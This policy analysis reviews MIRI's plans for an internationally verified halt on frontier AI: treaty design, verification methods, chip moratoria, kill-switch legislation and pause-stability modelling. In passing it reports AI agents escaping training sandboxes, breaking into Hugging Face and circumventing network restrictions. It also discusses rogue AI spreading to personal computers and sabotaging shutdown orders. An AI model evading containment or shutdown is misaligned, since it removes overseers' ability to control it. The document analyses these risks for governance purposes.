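One objection is that the limits would harm science. Scher and colleagues reply that the ban would be narrow and would allow safe applications such as self-driving cars. They hope for negligible damage outside AI, but accept that the ban might have to be "somewhat broad within AI". According to Scher's later paper, this could mean requiring researchers in high-risk areas to register their plans, submit results for review before publication and stop working in public code repositories.

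A second objection, apart from the general worry about giving governments so much power, concerns surveillance. MIRI replies that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, and that inspectors could rely on non-invasive methods such as interviews. It also notes that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research. But Scher's list of options includes polygraphs, sting operations, monitoring software on work computers and secure offices where researchers may not bring their own devices. Scher does not recommend using them all, and warns that governments could misuse some for political repression. MIRI's promise of non-invasive checks would be more convincing if MIRI said which of Scher's options it would rule out.

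MIRI has no complete reply to the complaint that the boundaries are vague. Scher's paper doesn't address what to ban, and it acknowledges that the later effects of research are hard to predict. For example, a faster way to train a medical model might also work for a general one. Scher and colleagues have a partial solution for the medium-sized training runs that their treaty would allow. Inspectors would permit only approved methods, perhaps from a whitelist, so they would not have to judge how dangerous each new idea was. Researchers would still need a definition of what is banned to know whether they could legally pursue an idea.

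### Checking that banned research has stopped

Scher describes 28 ways to verify a research ban: eight aimed at secret projects, twelve at organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five at the use of declared chips, and three at proliferation. With existing methods, governments could set up whistleblower channels, interview researchers and use their intelligence services. They could also require several employees of each company to sign statements that it is doing no banned research, although competent cheats would lie in these statements.

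Most of the checks on chip use still need substantial research:

- Inspectors have no ready way to prove which data a developer used to train a model.
- Chips cannot easily prove which model they are running. The closest precedent is the copy protection on digital media, which has a poor record.
- AI classifiers could search users' requests and models' answers for banned research, but users may disguise it. Companies would also struggle to prove that they were monitoring everything.
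- Evaluators cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do, so they cannot certify that it is unable to do AI research.

The last problem also affects one of the original 35 interventions. Barnett and colleagues give a high grade to adding a ban on AI research to a model's specification, the document that sets out how it should behave. A medium grade would be fairer because, although the rule is easy to write, it is hard to make a model follow it reliably. Scher says that training models to refuse such research still faces significant robustness problems.

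Scher considers secret data centres the hardest challenge. A 2025 study by Barnett found that about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had been developed with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. The draft treaty would let people own twice that many without monitoring, so a small secret laboratory could do useful research on hardware that is legal to own.

The laboratory would have more trouble using its results. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so it would eventually need more chips. If it tried to use a monitored data centre, inspectors reviewing the training code could notice an unfamiliar method. Reviewing code this way is one of Scher's most promising suggestions, because inspectors don't have to find the laboratory. The review would not help if the cheat had a large data centre that nobody knew about.

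A ban would also reduce the number of people attempting frontier research. Scher informally guesses that the research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, depending on how credible enforcement was. Automation could undo much of this reduction. Today a secret project needs both experts and chips, but once AI can do the research, it will need only chips. But closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. Scher is uncertain how easy verification would be.

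### Emergency shutdown

A short appendix to Barnett and colleagues' paper covers emergencies such as a rogue AI or a criminal using AI for a large cyberattack. It lists four kinds of measures but does not grade their readiness.

Responders would first have to find the computers running the AI, for example by tracing its internet address. Tools that recognise AI-written text might help. Finding them could be fairly simple if the AI was in a few data centres, but Barnett and colleagues warn that tracking it could be "effectively impossible" if it had copied itself to many personal computers.

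Meanwhile, other measures would slow a rogue AI's spread. Cloud providers, financial services and online job sites could check that their customers were human, so that the AI could not easily rent chips or earn money. Companies could find and fix security flaws before the AI exploited them, and governments could ask the public not to cooperate with it.

Switching off an AI confined to known data centres is technically straightforward. For one that had spread widely, Barnett and colleagues suggest research into shutting down parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulse weapons and using cyberweapons on a large scale. They do not know whether these measures would work. The measures would also do great harm to the public, since a blackout would affect hospitals.

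The remaining measure is to protect systems that a rogue AI might disrupt, such as stock markets, power grids and supply chains. Fail-safes would stop a fault in one part from bringing down the rest. This would limit the damage even if nobody could find the AI.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, also doubts that a wide outbreak could be stopped. He told Hall in an interview for *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", because someone can unplug a cable, but that a global one is almost impossible. This supports MIRI's emphasis on preventing dangerous models from spreading, since the emergency measures are least reliable in a wide outbreak, when governments would need them most.

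### Kill switches in Congress

Several politicians proposed legal kill switches in 2026. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Congressman Ted Lieu introduced on 23 July. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop running a model, cut off its users and shut it down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take these steps. The company could appeal, but it would have to obey during the appeal or risk a fine of up to $20 million a day.

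The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of compute, and companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. An incident counts if, for example, an AI sabotages an order to shut it down, or unintentionally kills ten people or causes $100 million of damage.

This would be useful in some emergencies, but it is much narrower than an off switch:

- A laboratory that had not yet sold anything would fall outside the bill, however powerful its model.
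- The shutdown powers that the bill lists concern running models and do not mention stopping a training run.
- The Secretary could issue an order only after an incident. A halt is meant to prevent one.
- If a company had published a model's weights, it could switch off its own service but not other people's copies.

The definition of an incident also excludes events during structured testing. This could cause arguments, because the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 had escaped from cybersecurity training and tests.

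The bill was still in committee in mid-September. That month, the Senate blocked a separate proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, when Senator John Kennedy sought unanimous consent for it (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further and ban superintelligence (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026), but Congress had no timetable for a vote. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment that would let the government turn off data centres as well as models in a dire emergency, Computer Weekly reports. This is closer to what MIRI wants, but it would apply only in Britain.

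### OpenAI's internal halt system

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a central system the company has built for its own research. The system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also trains its frontier models without live internet access.

The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to decide. In September, an OpenAI agent got around its network restrictions during training. Monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and staff began a review three minutes later, but they took two and a half hours to end the job, according to 吴's (2026) Chinese news report, *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*. According to Scribner, OpenAI had already changed its procedures after the Hugging Face break-in to require responders to pause suspicious activity unless they identified a false alarm within 30 minutes.

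The system shows that a developer can stop its own work quickly when it knows where the work is running. It cannot reach other companies' data centres or escaped copies of a model. OpenAI also decides when to use it. Vermeer warns that companies have little incentive to shut down their systems, because doing so costs them money and helps their competitors.

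## The plans for a halt, the draft treaty and the response

Besides the 35 interventions, a halt needs a plan for who will use them and when. Barnett and colleagues compare five plans. They devised two, Last-minute Wake-up and Chip Production Moratorium. The other three, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2024), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), were among the few published plans with enough detail to assess.

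| Plan | What governments would control | When they would act |
|---|---|---|
| Last-minute Wake-up | Existing chips, AI research and the spread of models; possibly inference and post-training | After AI has done substantial harm |
| Chip Production Moratorium | The fabs that make AI chips | Before the chips that dangerous AI needs exist |
| A Narrow Path | Large training runs, through licences; dangerous capabilities such as self-improvement | At once in each country, then by treaty for 20 years |
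| Keep the Future Human | Compute, through mechanisms on the chips; also stricter legal liability | Before AI is autonomous, general and smarter than humans |
| Superintelligence Strategy | Rivals' projects, through threats of sabotage; chip exports and model weights | When a rival nears a destabilising capability |

Barnett and colleagues rate each intervention as required, maybe required or helpful for each plan. "Maybe required" can mean that there are several ways to do the same job, such as overseeing researchers. It can also mean that nobody knows yet whether the job will need doing, since some controls matter only if dangerous models exist before the halt begins. A helpful intervention supports part of a plan but isn't essential. The ratings for the three plans by other writers depend partly on what Barnett and colleagues think each plan implicitly relies on.

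All five plans require substantial control over compute, and most also require secure weights and limits on open release. What else a plan requires depends on when it starts. Last-minute Wake-up starts latest and has the most to control, because leaders deal with an emergency first and set up worldwide chip monitoring afterwards, when dangerous models may already be running.

*Keep the Future Human* relies mainly on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are still years from widespread use. *Superintelligence Strategy* could begin without a treaty, but it can stop only projects that a rival detects and is willing to attack.

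### Could a chip moratorium buy decades?

Chip Production Moratorium is the simplest of the five plans to verify. Governments would stop dozens of advanced fabs from making new AI chips, which rivals could easily check. Barnett and colleagues think one side might impose it alone as a last resort. They describe controls on existing chips and on research as helpful extensions that "may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades".

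That claim assumes that the chips needed for dangerous AI have not been built yet. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that AI compute would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. If growth followed the two-year forecast, the world had about five times as much AI compute in December 2026 as in July 2025.

If a moratorium began now, companies could still train frontier models in existing data centres. Assuming 8-bit arithmetic, as the treaty does, 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 12 days. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less compute than that.

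Methods would also keep improving. Suppose that available compute grows by a factor of *h* each year, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *r*. A moratorium removes *h* but leaves *r*. If dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in *T* years, the delay is:

*T* × log *h* ÷ log *r*

Tenfold growth in two years makes *h* about 3.2. These are the delays at the two rates of improvement used earlier:

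| | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Delay if dangerous AI is 5 years away | 5.2 years | 3.2 years |
| How far away it must be for a 20-year delay | 19 years | 31 years |

The real delay would probably be longer, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments and old chips would wear out. But wear alone would not offset better methods. Even if the stock of chips halved every three years, each year compute would fall by only about a fifth while methods improved threefold. The moratorium could plausibly last for decades, since even an advanced country would need over ten years to replicate the chip supply chain, according to an estimate on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But it would delay dangerous AI by decades only if methods nearly stopped improving, which would probably require adding the research restrictions that Barnett and colleagues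 treat as optional.

### Why the treaty keeps the chips

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would instead let fabs keep working and existing chips stay in use under inspection, so that people could go on using today's AI. Scher and colleagues also think this makes the treaty easier for governments to accept.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement would already have the chips it needed, and that other countries might have little time to stop it. If governments had dismantled the chips and the supply chain, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The researchers are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would make up for this, but they accept that they may not have struck the best balance.

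Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, in reply to critics who would ignore existing chips because new ones will soon outnumber them. A hidden cluster large enough for a banned training run does not become safer when the rest of the world buys more hardware.

### A coalition led by two rivals

The treaty would set up a coalition under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council would act by consensus. A technical body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules, and either Council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the training thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Other countries could recommend amendments but could not vote on them unless they joined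 the Council.

Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as reflecting where power over AI lies. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else might reach the frontier in a couple of years.

Each power would use its own intelligence services to check compliance, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both, so neither would have to trust the body. A country that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and could face up to 20 such inspections a year.

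This part of the draft has a serious gap because the Council must approve every challenge inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The two countries most able to build superintelligence would therefore be the hardest to inspect without their consent. Their intelligence services could still look for each other's hidden sites, but only from outside.

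### Export controls and enforcement

Countries outside the coalition would normally be unable to buy AI chips or chipmaking equipment. Members could buy chips freely as long as inspectors tracked the chips, which would give countries a reason to join. The Council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no member could build up a large stock and then leave.

A member accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the Council found a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. Members could also impose visa bans or appeal to the UN Security Council.

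As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The member would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the Council would review the action. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents.

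Those precedents involve attacks on a much weaker country. Between the United States and China, the treaty's final sanction would work much like the threats in *Superintelligence Strategy*, although both sides would have agreed beforehand on what justified an attack. That could reduce the risk of misunderstanding, but striking a nuclear power would still be extremely dangerous.

A member could leave with 12 months' notice but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues concede that this would be hard to enforce. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

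### How the halt would begin and end

Because governments are not ready to sign such a treaty, Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical path in six stages:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips.
2. They exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems and give notice of large training runs.
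3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The treaty comes into force.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, while governments prepare for its effects on jobs and security.
6. The world builds superintelligence under continued safeguards.

This resembles how earlier arms control developed, but the ban on large training runs comes only at stage four. Chips would keep spreading in the meantime, so slow progress through the early stages could undermine the later ones.

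The treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once alignment researchers (who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) had years of success and agreed on which methods work. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to continue development. These conditions are vague, because nobody has defined how much agreement or success would be enough. Since the Council acts by consensus, either power could keep the halt in place.

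Scher and colleagues say that the political will for the treaty does not exist. They expect leaders who understand the danger to act, and think that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough. But they also quote Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation, and he still rejects a halt. Leaders may likewise understand the danger and conclude that stopping is worse or cannot be done.

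### Who has taken up the proposal

At least two later works cite the July 2025 paper. Ansari uses its readiness grades as evidence about chip controls. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites it for the point that governments may come to want major restrictions on AI. Of the two, only Ansari's citation comes from outside MIRI. Neither citation is a test of the five plans, and the more detailed arguments are about the wider idea of a halt.

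*The Closing Window*, from August 2026, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, including smuggled chips, training spread over many small sites, public dependence on AI, and war between the United States and China. Barnett considers five of them almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in methods, new ways of building AI, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can spread by itself.

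The argument about dangerous models is the most useful addition to the earlier paper. A company that trained a dangerous model could not fix the problem by deleting it, because training normally creates many copies of the weights on different machines. The weights of even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Even an honest company would struggle to prove to a rival government that no copy remained, so authorities would have to monitor inference from then on.

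This weakens the case for the treaty's focus on training. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously able to contribute much to building superintelligence, but that judgement seems much less certain after the OpenAI break-ins of 2026.

Barnett recommends acting early because nobody can tell in advance where the points of no return are. This uncertainty is a good reason to take cheap steps, such as registering chips and protecting whistleblowers, but a weaker reason to take expensive ones, because it also makes it hard to say how much harm a year's delay would do.

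### How long could rivals keep a pause?

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks when two rivals would both prefer to keep an agreement. The question applies equally to MIRI's treaty, though Gan cites no MIRI work and tests a different proposal, the AI Futures Project's Plan A. In that plan, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause when AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040.

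Gan's model has a leader and a follower six months behind. At first, the follower gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower gets less from those ideas as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up.

Suppose both countries pause, so neither model improves, but compute keeps doubling every six months. If the follower starts a secret project later in the pause, it has more chips and catches up sooner. It would need 8.6 months to catch up if it started after one year, and 5.7 months if it started after two. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover such a project and respond.

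More monitoring can make up for a shorter response time, but only up to a point. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both cooperate, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. A country that is caught cheating ends up in the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the rate of detection per month, *m*, satisfies:

*m* ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)) ÷ response time in months = 0.383 ÷ response time

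Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating and loses 27*m* to monitoring, so it will accept a monitoring rate *m* of at most 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.056. The two conditions are compatible only if the response time is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9, after which the monitoring needed outweighs the gain from cooperating.

| Assumption | Response time needed | Cooperation lasts until |
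|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 5.4 months | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | Month 31.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.9 months | Month 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never starts |

Shared safety research helps because it makes cooperation less risky and so more valuable. Cheaper monitoring lets countries buy more monitoring. Gan assumes a 36-month pause, and by month 31.8 a cheater could not catch up before the pause ended, so that month does not really mark a breakdown.

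These dates are not forecasts, because they are sensitive to the values assigned to survival and control, and Gan says there is no evidence to use in choosing those values. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months and the baseline agreement could never begin.

The mechanism matters more than the dates. As long as compute grows during a pause, the time to respond eventually shrinks towards zero, which is a serious problem for a halt meant to last decades. MIRI's draft treaty partly addresses this by allowing a cap on chip production, and its inspections would keep a secret project from using most of a country's chips. Gan's model suggests that the cap should be central to the treaty, but the draft makes it optional.

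In the model, a 32% chance of catching a secret project in time is enough, at the start of the pause, to deter a government that cares only about its expected payoff. MIRI could not accept those odds, because it thinks a single successful project anywhere could kill everyone. By Gan's formula, reducing a cheat's chance of success to 5% would take about 0.25 detections a month, more than four times what either country would pay for. To reach that rate, governments would have to value survival far more than they do in the model, or find much cheaper ways to monitor.

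### The case for a shorter pause

Critics of a long halt can argue that a shorter, better-timed pause would achieve much of the safety with fewer downsides. Developers could stop at roughly human-level AI and use those systems for alignment research. Thousands of AI systems working day and night might finish in a few years what would take people decades. MIRI's treaty would rule this out if the systems needed for the work did not exist yet, because it bans the training runs that would produce them.

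Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level systems may be unable to solve the problem, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The systems might also be misaligned, in which case people could not trust their research. These are good reasons not to rely entirely on automation, but they do not show that it would fail. Scher and colleagues accept that the approach might work if developers were far more careful than they are now, and that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially.

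MIRI's best answer is that governments can end a long halt early if the problem turns out to be easier than expected, but may find it difficult to extend a pause if they have prepared only for a short one. That supports building an agreement that could last for decades, but it does not settle how long governments should keep it in force. Someone who expects automated research to work will want to end the halt much sooner than MIRI does.

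Others would rather build defences, as societies do against most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may take far fewer resources to carry out than to stop, and that attackers could have the advantage for a time even where defence eventually wins. Their argument is convincing for some weapons, but better defences would still be useful during a halt because a hidden project might escape detection.

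If leaders came to suspect a secret project during a long halt, they might have to choose between trusting the treaty and abandoning it to build superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger and cannot say how well their safeguards would prevent it.

### Where governments and companies stand

The pauses of late 2026 were company decisions. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited internet access. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. No rival government could check what either company did during its pause.

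The White House accord of September 2026 involves a government but is also voluntary. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six American companies have agreed under the accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Auditors could give the US government more information about American developers, which the early stages of MIRI's plan would need. But the accord does not bind Chinese companies or let either country inspect the other.

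A verified halt would need the United States and China to accept limits and let each other check compliance. As a much smaller first step, Barnett suggests that the two governments could tell each other where their major AI data centres are.
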